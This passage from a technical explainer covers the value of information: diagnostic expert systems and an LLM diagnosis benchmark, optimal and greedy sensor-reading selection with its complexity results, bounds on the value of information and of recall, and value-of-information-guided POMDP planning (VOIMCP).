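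The study compared Pathfinder with Nathwani's own judgement, so it couldn't show whether Pathfinder identified the true disease or could do better than Nathwani. It also provides little evidence about Pathfinder's choice of questions, because the pathologist consulted the recommendations only when unsure what to enter next and did no expensive tests, where weighing value against cost matters most.

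Nathwani and colleagues (1997), in *Evaluation of an Expert-System on Lymph-Node Pathology*, tested Pathfinder with 19 pathologists and 30 slides on which two experts had agreed on a diagnosis. The pathologists were right 40% of the time with Pathfinder and 32% without it. Those who started without it improved from 27% to 44% when they switched to it, while those who started with it went from 35% to 37% when they stopped using it. Both groups may have improved because the second set of slides was easier or because the training helped. The group using Pathfinder was ahead by 7 or 8 points in each half of the study, which is a better guide to its effect than the first group's 17-point rise. Nathwani and colleagues also found that the program combined evidence better than the pathologists did, so the gain may not have come from better questions.

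In a comparison on 57 biopsies, three pathologists using the commercial version, Intellipath, were right 63% to 72% of the time, against 93% or more with a rival program that matched cases to fixed diagnostic patterns.

### Accuracy against the cost of tests

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced a benchmark in which a doctor or an AI system asks questions, orders tests step by step, and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case record and reveals only what the participant asks for. The benchmark records accuracy and the cost of the investigation. OpenAI's GPT-4o diagnosed 49.3% of cases correctly at an average cost of $2,745, while its o3 model diagnosed 78.6% correctly at $7,850. Newer models have since replaced both. MAI-DxO, a system the researchers designed with physicians, achieved a better combination of accuracy and cost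 than the commercial models or the physicians they tested.

Switching from GPT-4o to o3 adds $5,105 per case and 29.3 correct diagnoses per hundred cases, or about $17,400 for each extra correct diagnosis. Some of that gain may come from o3 reasoning better about the same results rather than from the extra tests. Whether the gain is worth the price depends on what a correct diagnosis changes. When Nathwani drew up Pathfinder's utilities, he sorted its 60 or so diseases into 36 groups whose members had the same treatment and prognosis. A test that only distinguishes two diseases in the same group raises the accuracy score without changing the patient's treatment.

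## Temperature sensors in a building: the cost of choosing the best observations

A battery-powered temperature sensor could take a reading every hour, but each reading uses energy. In *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, Krause and Guestrin (2014) asked which k of the 24 hourly readings such a sensor should take. There are 134,596 ways to choose 6 hours out of 24, and about 2.7 million ways to choose 12. By comparison, a doctor with ten possible tests has 1,024 sets of tests to choose from.

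The score of a set of readings is the sum of a reward for every hour of the day, including hours without a reading. The reward for an hour depends only on how probable each temperature is at that hour, given the readings. If the reward is minus the entropy, the best readings are those that leave the least total uncertainty. The reward can also be the best expected utility a heating controller could get by choosing an action for that hour. In that case, the total with the readings minus the total without them is the value of information.

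### A fixed set or a conditional plan

The sensor could take readings at the same times every day or follow a conditional plan. In Krause and Guestrin's illustration, it takes a reading in the morning, then another in the evening if the morning was warm, or at noon if it was cool.

A made-up example shows why this can help. Suppose the temperature is either high or low. In the morning, the two are equally likely. A high morning always leads to a high noon, while after a low morning, noon is equally likely to be high or low. A low noon always leads to a low evening, while after a high noon, the evening is equally likely to be high or low. The sensor can take two readings, and a controller earns 1 each time it guesses the temperature correctly using only the readings so far.

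| Readings | Expected score out of 3 |
|---|---|
| noon and evening | 2.5 |
| morning and noon | 2.625 |
| morning and evening | 2.75 |
| morning, then evening if it was high or noon if it was low | 2.875 |

After a high morning reading, a noon reading is useless because the noon temperature is already known. After a low morning reading, a noon reading shows the noon temperature and also helps predict the evening temperature. No fixed pair of reading times therefore suits both kinds of day.

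### Solving the day one stretch at a time

Krause and Guestrin found a fast way to calculate the best fixed set and the best conditional plan for a single sensor. They assume the temperatures form a chain, in which each hour's temperature depends on the past only through the hour before. Given the temperature at 2 pm, earlier readings don't help predict the rest of the day, because knowing a variable in the middle of a chain closes the path through it, as in the university's diagram. The readings therefore divide the day into stretches, and the total reward is the sum of each stretch's reward.

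Suppose the temperature is again high or low, and each hour it switches with probability 0.1. A controller that has just seen a reading guesses correctly for certain. An hour later it is right with probability 0.9, and two hours later with probability 0.82. A stretch that begins with a reading is therefore worth 1 if it lasts one hour, 1.9 for two hours, 2.72 for three, 3.476 for four and 4.181 for five. If the sensor covers six hours with two readings and takes the first at the start, the possible totals are:

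| Second reading | Length of the stretches in hours | Total |
|---|---|---|
| hour 2 | 1 and 5 | 1 + 4.181 = 5.181 |
| hour 3 | 2 and 4 | 1.9 + 3.476 = 5.376 |
| hour 4 | 3 and 3 | 2.72 + 2.72 = 5.44 |
| hour 5 | 4 and 2 | 3.476 + 1.9 = 5.376 |
| hour 6 | 5 and 1 | 4.181 + 1 = 5.181 |

To place three readings, the algorithm tries each possible time for the next one and looks up the best way to place the remaining readings in the hours after it. It can look this up because it solves the problem for fewer readings first. This technique is called dynamic programming.

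With n possible times and a budget of B readings, the algorithm needs about B × n³/6 evaluations of an expected reward. Choosing 12 of 24 possible times takes about 28,000 evaluations. Choosing 24 of 48 takes about 440,000, while the number of possible sets rises from 2.7 million to 32 trillion.

A conditional plan also depends on the values of the readings. If each reading can take ten values, 12 readings can produce up to a trillion sequences. The algorithm doesn't need to treat these sequences separately, because only the latest reading matters for predicting what comes next. With d possible values, it needs about d³ × B × n³/6 evaluations, or 28 million here. A computer can do these evaluations in advance, and the sensor then only has to look up its next reading time in a table.

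The calculation takes longer if the analyst can look at the observations in any order, as when asking an expert to label some words in a sentence. One label can make it worth going back to an earlier word, so the algorithm must also decide how to split the remaining budget between the words before and after the one just labeled. This multiplies the number of evaluations by B again.

### Tests on temperatures, DNA and text

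Krause and Guestrin tested the method on 19 days of hourly temperatures from a sensor network at Intel's research laboratory in Berkeley. They combined data from three neighbouring sensors to get 53 daily series. They sorted the temperatures into ten two-degree bands and estimated separate probabilities of change for four parts of the day.

They compared the best fixed set and the best conditional plan with two simpler methods. One spaced the readings evenly, and the other, a greedy method, repeatedly added whichever reading improved the total most. When the sensor could take fewer than about half of the 24 readings, the optimal methods reduced expected uncertainty by several percent more than either simpler method. With more readings, the greedy set was almost identical to the best fixed set, but the conditional plan's advantage over the fixed set seemed to grow.

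A greedy method can go wrong because its early choices limit its later ones. Suppose an analyst uses the two-state model above to reconstruct a five-hour period afterwards from two readings. The best single reading is at hour 3, so the greedy method takes it first, and any second reading then brings the expected score to 4.62. Readings at hours 2 and 4 would give 4.7.

The second test was on DNA. CpG islands are stretches of the genome rich in the sequence cytosine–guanine, and biologists believe they lie mainly near the start of genes. Krause and Guestrin took windows of 50 bases around both ends of six known islands and chose which bases to ask an expert about. With six questions, the optimal method's error rate was 25% lower than the greedy method's. However, both methods were maximising the margin between the most probable label and the runner-up, and they scored about the same on it.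 The difference in errors may therefore be partly due to luck, especially with only six islands.

In the third test, the program labelled words as parts of the names of people, places, organisations or other things. Asking an expert to label three words in each of ten 50-word sequences raised the average accuracy score by more than 5%. In one case the program had mislabelled both words of the name "P. Simmons". After the expert corrected the label for "Simmons", the program corrected the label for "P." itself.

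### Why a second sensor makes the problem much harder

The method depends on a reading separating the past from the future. A single reading no longer does this when there are two sensors in neighbouring rooms whose temperatures are related. Suppose the second room's sensor takes a reading at 2 pm and the first room's sensor takes one at 4 pm. The 2 pm reading is still useful for predicting the second room's temperature at 5 pm, and so are the first room's earlier readings. The algorithm therefore can't use a single reading to divide the problem into parts and solve them separately.

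Krause and Guestrin proved that a fast method for the general problem almost certainly doesn't exist. One difficulty is calculating the value of a given set of observations. The diagram test for the university's grade predictions runs in linear time, but it shows only whether an observation could have any value. How much value it has depends on every combination of results that would change the action.

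A doctor gives a patient ten tests whose results are independent given whether the patient has the disease. If all the tests are equally accurate, the doctor only needs to know how many were positive, which leaves 11 cases. If every test has a different accuracy, the 1,024 combinations of results can give 1,024 different probabilities of disease, and the value of the tests depends on which of these are above the treatment threshold.

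Krause and Guestrin showed that calculating the decision-theoretic value of observations is #P-complete, even if the observations are independent given a single cause. A #P-complete problem is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical puzzle. For example, if a complicated circuit connects 20 switches to a lamp, it is easy to check whether one setting lights the lamp, but counting all the settings that do may require checking about a million. They also proved that no fast method can always estimate the value to within any fixed factor, unless P = NP.

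This is consistent with the success of the normal approximation for a patient's tests. That method assumed only two possible states, disease and no disease. In Krause and Guestrin's proof, the cause has many possible values, and enormous payoffs occur with tiny probability. For more ordinary payoffs, they point out that simulation can estimate the value with a small absolute error, provided that the probabilities can be updated quickly.

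The other difficulty is the number of sets to compare. Krause and Guestrin proved that finding the best set is NP^PP-complete for polytrees, which are diagrams that contain no loops even if the direction of the arrows is ignored. Choosing readings for two linked chains, like the sensors in neighbouring rooms, is also NP^PP-complete. An example of an NP^PP-complete problem is a lamp controlled by 40 switches, where a person sets 20 and coin tosses set the other 20. The problem is to decide whether the person can choose settings that light the lamp more than half the time. A direct search would try about a million settings and, for each one, check about a million outcomes of the coin tosses to count how many light the lamp. Computer scientists believe that problems combining searching and counting in this way are much harder than problems that involve only one of the two, though nobody has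 proved it.

These results are surprising because updating the probabilities in a polytree is quick once the observations have been made. The dynamic programme does extend to trees with only a few branches, but it has to solve a separate problem for every connected piece of the tree, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of branches.

Hardness results describe the worst case, and the problem may be much easier for a particular building. For several sensors, Krause and Guestrin suggest optimising one sensor's timetable while keeping the others fixed, then doing the same for the next sensor, and repeating until nothing improves. This method can stop at a timetable that isn't the best. To keep the calculation manageable, they use only the latest reading from each sensor. This can underestimate the value of a timetable but never overestimate it, because extra information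 can't reduce the best expected utility.

They tested it in a building where a controller adjusted the lamps and blinds. The utility combined the occupants' preferences with the cost of energy. Three light sensors could each take up to ten readings a day. One reading per sensor gave almost the same utility as ten, and the sensors' batteries could last three times as long without a significant loss of utility. This was a small trial in one building, but unlike the other three tests, it measured the quality of decisions.

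### Diminishing returns and the 63% guarantee

Since the best set is so hard to find, it would help to know how much worse a greedy choice can be. Krause and Guestrin (2012) answered this for information gain, the expected reduction in entropy, in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, which dates from 2005.

Their answer relies on submodularity, a mathematical form of diminishing returns. Let F(A) be the worth of a set of observations A. Then F is submodular if adding an observation x to a small set always helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one:

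F(A with x) − F(A) ≥ F(B with x) − F(B), whenever B contains A and x is not in B

*Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith, 2026) illustrates this with sensors that each cover a disc of ground. A new sensor adds less coverage when there are many others, because more of its disc is already covered.

George Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that if F is submodular, starts at 0 and never falls when an observation is added, then a greedy choice of k observations has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best choice. Suppose the best k observations together have value V*, and the greedy method has so far reached V. Adding all of the best k to the current set would bring its value to at least V*. By diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of them separately to the current set sum to at least V* − V, so at least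 one of them would add (V* − V)/k or more. The greedy method adds an observation at least as good, so each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, and after k steps at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap is left. This guarantees 75% of the best value for two observations and 65% for ten, and the guarantee never falls below 63%.

For example, suppose six fair coins are hidden and an analyst can use two of three sensors. The first sensor shows coins 1 to 3, the second shows coins 4 to 6, and the third shows coins 2 to 5. Each coin carries one bit of information. The greedy method starts with the third sensor, which shows four coins, and can then add only one more coin, for five bits in total. The best pair is the first and second sensors, which together show all six coins.

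Krause and Guestrin used problems like this one to prove that no fast method can guarantee more than 63% of the largest possible information gain, unless P = NP. The greedy method's guarantee also helps in judging other methods. If a greedy set gains 2 bits, no set of the same size can gain more than about 3.2, so an analyst whose set gains 3 bits knows that it is within about 0.2 bits of the best.

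Information gain is submodular if the sensors' readings are independent once the hidden quantities are known, as when each sensor's random errors are unrelated to the others'. Without this condition, submodularity can fail, as in the example of the friend's coded message and the coin toss. Calculating the entropies exactly is #P-complete even for polytrees, but Krause and Guestrin showed that simulation can estimate them accurately enough that the guarantee is only slightly weaker.

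A common shortcut is to pick the sensor whose reading is most uncertain, given those already chosen. This tends to select sensors at the edge of a building, where part of their range is wasted on the area outside. Krause and Guestrin tested this shortcut by predicting average temperatures in different areas of the Intel laboratory. Five sensors chosen by information gain gave better predictions than 20 chosen by uncertainty. On data from 77 traffic detectors around San Francisco, sets chosen by uncertainty provided slightly less information than random sets.

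### Why the guarantee fails for decisions

The 63% guarantee doesn't extend to the value of information for a decision. In an example from Krause and Guestrin's paper on optimal selection, a program can label an item as one of two equally likely types or leave it unlabelled. A correct label scores 1, a wrong one −3, and no label 0. The program can make two independent observations, each right 75% of the time. After one observation, labelling has an expected score of 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0, which is no better than leaving the item unlabelled. After two observations that agree, labelling has a positive expected score.

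| Observations | Information gain (bits) | Value for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| one | 0.189 | 0 |
| two | 0.332 | 0.375 |

The second observation adds less information than the first but all of the value, as with the patient's two tests. The proof of the guarantee fails here because the separate gains sum to 0, while the joint gain is 0.375.

Researchers have tried to extend the guarantee to problems that are nearly submodular. Dutta and colleagues describe the submodularity ratio γ, the smallest possible ratio of the sum of the separate gains to the joint gain. A greedy choice is then worth at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best one. This is the usual 63% when γ is 1 and 39% when γ is 0.5. In the labelling example γ is 0, so the bound is zero. Greedy methods sometimes do well without any guarantee. Dutta and colleagues give the example of choosing sensors to minimise the long-run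 error in tracking a changing quantity, an objective that isn't submodular.

An analyst could instead choose observations by information gain and keep the guarantee, but it would then apply to the information gained rather than the payoff. In Howard's bidding problem, one bit about a rival's bid can be worth four times as much as one bit about the firm's own costs.

Choosing tests one at a time to maximise the information from each can also take far more tests than necessary to find an answer. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) describes a "treasure hunt" in which this happens. Suppose the answer is hidden in one of 1,024 places. Ten tests each reveal one binary digit of the place's number, and one more test at that place reveals the answer, so the best plan takes 11 tests. But a single digit gives no information about the answer, so a greedy method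 ignores the digit tests. It chooses slightly informative tests instead, which amounts to searching the places one by one and can take hundreds of tests. The paper notes that greedily maximising the value of information also does badly.

According to *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010), the best fixed set of observations, chosen in advance, is worth at least 63% of the best conditional plan in some problems with a fixed budget, such as choosing sensors that may fail independently. But when the aim is to reach a given goal at the lowest cost, with n possible observations, a fixed sequence can cost around n/log n times as much as a conditional plan, even when returns diminish.

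### The most that information could be worth

All these methods need to know the payoffs. Sometimes they are unknown when someone has to decide what to observe, for example when a company sets its privacy rules before it knows how it will use the data. Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, therefore ask how much a piece of information could be worth under the most favourable payoffs. They keep the probabilities and the order of events fixed, and look for the payoffs that maximise this ratio:

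best expected payoff with the information / best expected payoff without it

The payoffs can't be negative. In their example, from George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the used-car market, a car is equally likely to be good or a "lemon", and an inspection would reveal which. If the buyer earns 1 for buying a good car or refusing a lemon, and 0 otherwise, the expected payoff is 1 with the inspection and 0.5 without it, so the ratio of the two is 2.

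No other payoffs can give a higher ratio. The informed buyer's expected payoff has two parts, one from good cars and one from lemons. An uninformed buyer can secure either part by always buying or always refusing, and the larger part is at least half the total. By the same reasoning, perfect information can multiply the expected payoff by at most m in a single choice between m actions. In the umbrella problem, which has two actions, the perfect forecast raised the expected payoff from 7 to 8.8, a ratio of about 1.26.

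Unlike the value of information in the earlier examples, the ratio changes when the same amount is added to every payoff. If every payoff in the umbrella problem were 100 higher, the forecast would still be worth 1.8, but the ratio would fall to about 1.02. The ratio is most useful when it is small, because it then limits the relative gain from the information whatever the payoffs are. The limit doesn't apply to problems such as Howard's, where the firm can lose money.

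#### Perfect information

When there are several decisions, Berker and colleagues look for outcomes that conflict. Two outcomes conflict if reaching them would require different actions in situations that the decision maker can't tell apart. For example, buying a good car conflicts with refusing a lemon. The largest possible ratio for perfect information is the size of the largest group of outcomes that a fully informed plan could reach and in which every two outcomes conflict, so it is always a whole number. This result assumes that the decision maker remembers everything it has seen and done.

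Finding this number is NP-complete, meaning that a proposed plan is easy to check but the best one is probably hard to find. The proof turns the problem of covering as many items as possible with a limited number of sets, as in the six-coin example, into a decision problem. So unless P = NP, no fast method can always reach more than 63% of the true number.

The problem becomes manageable if each information state leaves only a few situations open. The running time is roughly proportional to the sum, over the information states, of (1 + number of actions) raised to the power of the number of situations that state leaves open. With two actions, the term for an information state with three open situations is 27, but for one with 20 it is about 3.5 billion.

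#### Memory

Berker and colleagues also measure the value of recall, which is what a forgetful decision maker would gain from remembering everything it once knew. Perfect information can be worth more, because it includes things the decision maker never knew. In an example from their earlier paper, *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024), the best expected payoff is 3/2 with perfect recall and 2 with perfect information.

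The value of recall need not be a whole number. Suppose an agent starts in one of five rooms arranged in a ring, chosen at random, and sees which room it is in. Neighbouring rooms share a switch but need it in opposite settings, and the agent earns 1 if it sets both of its room's switches correctly. An agent that remembers its room always succeeds. An agent that forgets must use the same settings whichever room it started in, so it can't succeed in two neighbouring rooms and succeeds in at most two of the five. Its best expected payoff is 2/5, so memory multiplies the payoff by 5/2.

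Calculating the largest possible value of recall is harder still. The problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every possible reply?" Even checking a proposed plan is hard, because it means comparing the plan with everything a forgetful agent could do. Berker and colleagues point out that the powerful programs for solving NP problems therefore don't apply to the value of recall, although they could help with the value of perfect information.

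## A robot with noisy sensors: planning without branching on every reading

A robot's actions change the world it is observing and affect what it can observe next, whereas reading a temperature sensor doesn't change the temperature. Researchers usually model the robot's kind of problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The robot can't see the state of the world directly. At each step it takes an action, receives a reward that depends on the state and the action, and then gets a noisy reading of the new state. The model specifies the probability of each new state and each reading, along with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

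The robot's history is the list of its actions and readings so far, so each history is an information state. The history matters for choosing the next action only through the robot's belief, which is the probability it assigns to each possible state.

Suppose a robot has to report, at each of two steps, which of two rooms a target is in. It earns 1 for each correct report and sees its score only at the end. At first it believes the target is in the left room with probability 0.8. After the first report, the target changes rooms with probability 0.1, so the probability that it is in the left room falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The robot then gets a reading from a sensor that is correct 90% of the time. A "left" reading raises the probability to about 0.96, and a "right" reading lowers it to about 0.24.

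### The curse of history

Closed-loop planning works out a response to every possible reading, while open-loop planning ignores future readings and chooses a sequence of actions in advance. With 3 actions and 10 possible readings, a closed-loop planner has 30 ways to extend each history, so after four steps there are 30⁴ = 810,000 histories. Researchers call this exponential growth the curse of history. An open-loop planner has only 3⁴ = 81 action sequences over the same four steps.

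A robot that has to act soon can examine only a small part of such a tree. If it has time to add 1,000 histories and spreads them evenly, closed-loop planning covers two steps, which take 30 + 900 histories. Open-loop planning covers five steps and most of a sixth. The closed-loop planner can plan how to react to readings but misses consequences more than two steps away, while the open-loop planner looks further ahead but can't plan those reactions.

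Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, combine the two. At each belief, their robot decides whether a reading is valuable enough to plan a response to it.

### When to ignore a reading

Let r(b, a) be the expected immediate reward of action a under belief b, and let d be the number of steps left. The two ways of planning the next step have these values:

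closed-loop value = maxₐ [ r(b, a) + γ · Σₒ P(o | b, a) · V(belief after a and o, d − 1) ]

open-loop value = maxₐ [ r(b, a) + γ · V(belief after a, d − 1) ]

Here o is a reading and V is the value of the rest of the plan. The closed-loop value is never lower than the open-loop value, for the same reason that free information can't hurt an ideal agent.

An older definition of the value of information in a POMDP compares a robot that always uses its readings with one that never does. Laouar and colleagues instead compare using the next reading with ignoring it, and let the robot decide again at each later step. V is therefore the value of a plan that may use some later readings and ignore others. The robot ignores the next reading if

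open-loop value ≥ closed-loop value − κ · |closed-loop value|

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With κ = 0.03, the robot accepts a loss of up to 3% of the closed-loop value. Poole's tests for the three-sensor problem were stricter, because they dropped an observation only when this cost nothing.

The table applies the rule to the two-room problem with κ = 0.03, a discount of 0.9, and sensors of different accuracy.

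| Sensor accuracy | Open-loop value | Closed-loop value | Loss from ignoring the reading | Loss allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.466 | 1.466 | 0 | 0.044 | ignore |
| 75% | 1.466 | 1.475 | 0.009 | 0.044 | ignore |
| 90% | 1.466 | 1.610 | 0.144 | 0.048 | use |

With the 70% sensor, the probability of the left room becomes 0.87 or 0.55 depending on the reading, but "left" is the better report either way. Some other planners save work by merging histories that lead to similar beliefs. Laouar and colleagues point out that such a planner would keep two beliefs like these apart, although the difference doesn't affect the decision.

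### How much the rule can lose

If no single reward is larger than R in size, Laouar and colleagues prove that the total loss over d steps is at most

κ · R / (1 − γ) · (1 − γᵈ) / (1 − γ)

The rule loses at most κ times the size of the plan's value at each step, which can't exceed R / (1 − γ), the total from earning R at every step forever. The last factor adds up the losses from all d steps, discounting the later ones.

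The bound on the robot's loss is κ / (1 − γ) times the most it could earn. With κ = 0.05, R = 1, γ = 0.9 and 10 steps, the robot could earn at most about 6.5, so the bound is 0.05 × 10 × 6.51, or about 3.3, which is half of what it could earn. Pokharel (2024), in *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments*, describes 0.95 as a common discount for POMDPs. At that discount, a κ of 0.05 would make the bound as large as the most the robot could earn.

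The bound is loose partly because the proof uses R / (1 − γ) = 10 as the limit on the plan's value even when only a few steps remain. If we instead use the most the robot could earn in the remaining steps, the bound falls from 3.3 to about 1.5. This tighter bound still assumes the worst case, where the robot loses the full allowance at every step. In the two-room problem, ignoring the 75% sensor lowers the value by 0.009, while the published bound is 0.57.

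### Building the choice into the search

Applying the rule exactly would require calculating the closed-loop value at every belief, which is the calculation the robot needs to avoid. Laouar and colleagues therefore give the planner two versions of every action. Both have the same effect on the world and earn the same reward, but one returns an ordinary reading and the other always returns the same blank, or "null", reading. An ordinary planning program can then decide whether to use a reading in the same way that it chooses between actions.

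Doubling the actions makes the worst case larger. With 3 actions and 10 readings, each history has 33 continuations (30 that use the reading and 3 that ignore it), so four steps can produce about 1.19 million histories instead of 810,000. But a plan that ignores the readings at two of the four steps produces only 30² × 3² = 8,100 histories.

Their program, VOIMCP, is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of actions by simulating many possible futures. Each simulation, or query, works as follows:

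1. Draw a possible state of the world from the robot's belief.
2. Choose the action with the highest score at the current history, simulate its result, and repeat from the new history.
3. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add it and estimate the value of the remaining steps by simulating random actions.
4. Use the total reward to update the average for each action along the path.

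An action's score is its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for actions the search has rarely tried. If an ordinary reading follows the action, the search subtracts κ times the absolute value of the average. Suppose an action averages 10 with the reading and 9.8 without it, and the search has tried both versions equally often, so their bonuses are equal. With κ = 0.03, the version with the reading scores 9.7 plus the bonus and the version without it scores 9.8 plus the bonus, so the search ignores the reading.

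In the experiments, the robot updated its belief and then replanned at every real step, so it ignored only simulated readings. The method reduces calculation, whereas the timetables for temperature sensors reduce the number of actual readings.

### Reducing the penalty over time

If κ is fixed, VOIMCP's estimate converges to the value of the best plan under the rule, which can be lower than the value of the best plan overall. The average error relative to this limit shrinks at best in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of queries.

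To remove that loss, Laouar and colleagues reduce κ as the search goes on, which they call annealing. They prove that if κ is always smaller than the exploration bonus divided by R, the estimate converges to the value of the best plan. The bonus shrinks as the search tries an action more often, so the penalty shrinks too.

This happens slowly because the bonus in the experiments is proportional to the fourth root of the number of visits to the history, divided by the square root of the number of times the search has tried the action. If an action keeps a constant share of the visits, a hundred times as many queries make its bonus only about three times smaller. A simple annealing schedule, tested with different starting values of κ, improved on a fixed κ by at most 2.5%, 4.1% and 3.4% on the three benchmarks.

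### Three benchmarks

The benchmarks were simulated tasks with many possible readings:

- In Target Tracking, an agent follows a moving target on a 10 × 10 grid. It knows its own position but gets only noisy measurements of the target's.
- In FieldVision RockSample, a robot collects valuable rocks and tries to avoid bad ones. After each action it gets noisy readings of the rocks' quality.
- In Laser Tag, a robot tries to tag a moving target on a 7 × 11 grid with eight obstacles. It measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in each direction, which gives about 1.5 million possible readings.

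Laouar and colleagues compared VOIMCP with three other planners. PO-UCT is the standard tree search on which they built VOIMCP, I-UCB POMCP adds a bonus for actions that lead to varied readings, and Open-Loop ignores all future readings. Each planner had between 100 and 1,000 queries per decision, and the results are averages over 1,000 trials.

VOIMCP had the highest average reward on all three benchmarks. Across all planners and budgets, the plotted averages range from roughly −600 to −320 in Target Tracking, 8 to 14 in RockSample, and −18.4 to −15.6 in Laser Tag. Among the planners other than Open-Loop, VOIMCP also searched deepest and branched least. The difference in branching matters most in Laser Tag, where some planners' trees had dozens of branches per history, compared with about five at most in Target Tracking.

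The best values of κ were 0.03 for Target Tracking, 0.02 for RockSample and 0.01 for Laser Tag. Laouar and colleagues chose these values by their results on the same benchmarks, but they report that VOIMCP beat the other planners with any κ from 0.01 to 0.2. The theoretical guarantee explains little of the success at the upper end of that range. With a discount of 0.9 and 10 steps, a κ of 0.2 allows a loss of 13, the full difference between the worst and best possible totals.

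Open-Loop, which ignores every future reading when it plans, sometimes worked better than standard planning. It beat PO-UCT in RockSample and I-UCB POMCP in both RockSample and Target Tracking. Laouar and colleagues attribute this to Open-Loop looking much further ahead, whereas a planner that branches on numerous, noisy readings can use up its queries within a few steps. Open-Loop still updated its belief after each real step, so it could react to what had already happened.

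This is consistent with the theorem that free information can't hurt, because the theorem doesn't account for the computation needed to use that information. With unlimited queries, PO-UCT would do at least as well as Open-Loop.

### Why seeking varied readings did worst

I-UCB POMCP was the worst planner on all three benchmarks. Its scoring rule comes from *Information-guided Planning* (do Carmo Alves, Varma and colleagues, 2023) and was designed for tasks where rewards are so rare that a search may never find one. The rule adds to an action's score the entropy of the readings that followed the action in the simulations, scaled to between 0 and 1, and gives this entropy less weight as the search makes more visits.

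Entropy was already a poor guide to value in Howard's bidding problem, and the entropy of a reading also includes the sensor's noise. A sensor that reported the result of a coin toss would have the highest possible entropy for a two-valued reading but provide no information. In the two-room problem, the 70% sensor's readings have an entropy of 0.97 bits and are worth nothing, while the 90% sensor's readings have an entropy of 0.89 bits and are worth 0.144. A search that picked the sensor with the higher entropy would therefore pick the worthless one.

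Laouar and colleagues similarly suggest that the planner may seek varied readings unrelated to the task's rewards, but they didn't test this explanation separately. Their comparison also left out part of the 2023 program, which changes both how the robot updates its belief and how it scores actions.

The complete program did well in some of the tasks it was designed for. In five foraging tasks, where the only reward comes from collecting items, it earned significantly more than the other fast planners. In the "Warehouse" task, for example, its average reward was 0.107, compared with 0.052 for the standard planner. It did less well in the Tiger problem, in which an agent has to open one of two doors, with treasure behind one and a tiger behind the other, and can first listen, at a small penalty. Its average reward was −52, far better than the standard planner's −425 but worse than a rival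 planner's −16. According to do Carmo Alves and colleagues, listening produces varied readings, so the program kept listening after it should have opened a door.

### When the method should fail

Laouar and colleagues expect their method to help most when the number of histories is the main obstacle to finding a good plan. The deeper search has to make up for the extra work of choosing among twice as many actions. If there are few possible readings, or if nearly every one matters, the robot does this extra work and saves little.

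They also warn that in some problems the search doesn't discover that readings are valuable. It may then keep choosing the versions of actions that ignore readings, although better plans would use them.

This is a real danger because, when the search adds a history, it estimates the remaining value with random actions, which make no use of a reading. The estimates reflect how useful a reading is only after the search has explored enough of the tree to find different best actions after different readings. If it has tried an action 50 times and there are 10 equally likely readings, each reading has come up only about five times. Until the search has explored further, the versions of the action with and without the reading have similar averages, and the penalty favours the one without it.

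A reading that is useful only in combination with a later one is even harder to value. The same difficulty made a doctor stop testing too early when two tests were worthless separately but valuable together. Annealing the penalty helps in the long run, but a robot with 1,000 queries may have to act before the penalty is small.

### An absolute limit on the loss

VOIMCP builds on a similar rule from *Belief-Dependent Macro-Action Discovery in POMDPs using the Value of Information* (Flaspohler, Roy and Fisher, 2020). Under that rule, the robot ignores a reading if doing so loses less than a fixed amount τ, whereas VOIMCP uses a fixed percentage. The part of their bound that depends on τ is τ · (1 − γᵈ) / (1 − γ). The bound of Laouar and colleagues has the same form, with τ replaced by κR / (1 − γ), the most their rule could lose in one step.

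Laouar and colleagues argue that a percentage is more general because it doesn't depend on the size of the rewards. This is true if every reward is multiplied by the same number. If the rewards in the two-room problem were 100 times larger, the loss from ignoring the 90% sensor would rise from 0.144 to 14.4. The percentage rule would use the sensor in both cases, while a fixed τ of 0.2 would ignore it with the original rewards and use it with the larger ones.

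A percentage allowance is instead affected by adding a constant to every reward. Suppose the robot received an extra 10 at each step whatever it did. The two values would rise to 20.61 and 20.466, so the loss would still be 0.144, but the allowance at κ = 0.03 would rise to about 0.62. The robot would then ignore the 90% sensor, although the extra reward gives it no reason to. With a fixed τ, its choice would stay the same.

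Flaspohler and colleagues also use the rule differently, in a program that computes values in advance for a sample of beliefs. Wherever readings are worth less than τ, the program links actions into a sequence that the robot carries out without using its readings, until it reaches a belief at which a reading is worth more. In their example, a marine robot tracking a plankton bloom is likely to manage without readings where the current is smooth and the bloom moves predictably, or where the bloom is far from beaches and its exact position matters little. Readings also help little where the sensors are very noisy.

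They tested the method on a tracking task with a 10 × 10 map. The target moved clockwise around the edge, with a 20% chance at each step of returning to the interior, where it wandered at random. Over 500 trials, their robot had an average reward of 3,040, compared with 2,800 for a closed-loop planner and 2,584 for a robot that used a reading only every 15 steps. When the target wandered at random everywhere, their robot had less opportunity to skip readings and did about as well as the closed-loop planner.

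A perfect closed-loop plan would have earned at least as much reward as one that ignored some readings, but the planner in the test only approximated a perfect plan from a limited sample of beliefs. Using every reading led the robot to a wider range of beliefs, which the sample covered less well. As Flaspohler and colleagues increased τ, the reward first rose because planning became easier, then fell because the robot was ignoring readings it needed.

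### Checking the next action without the full tree

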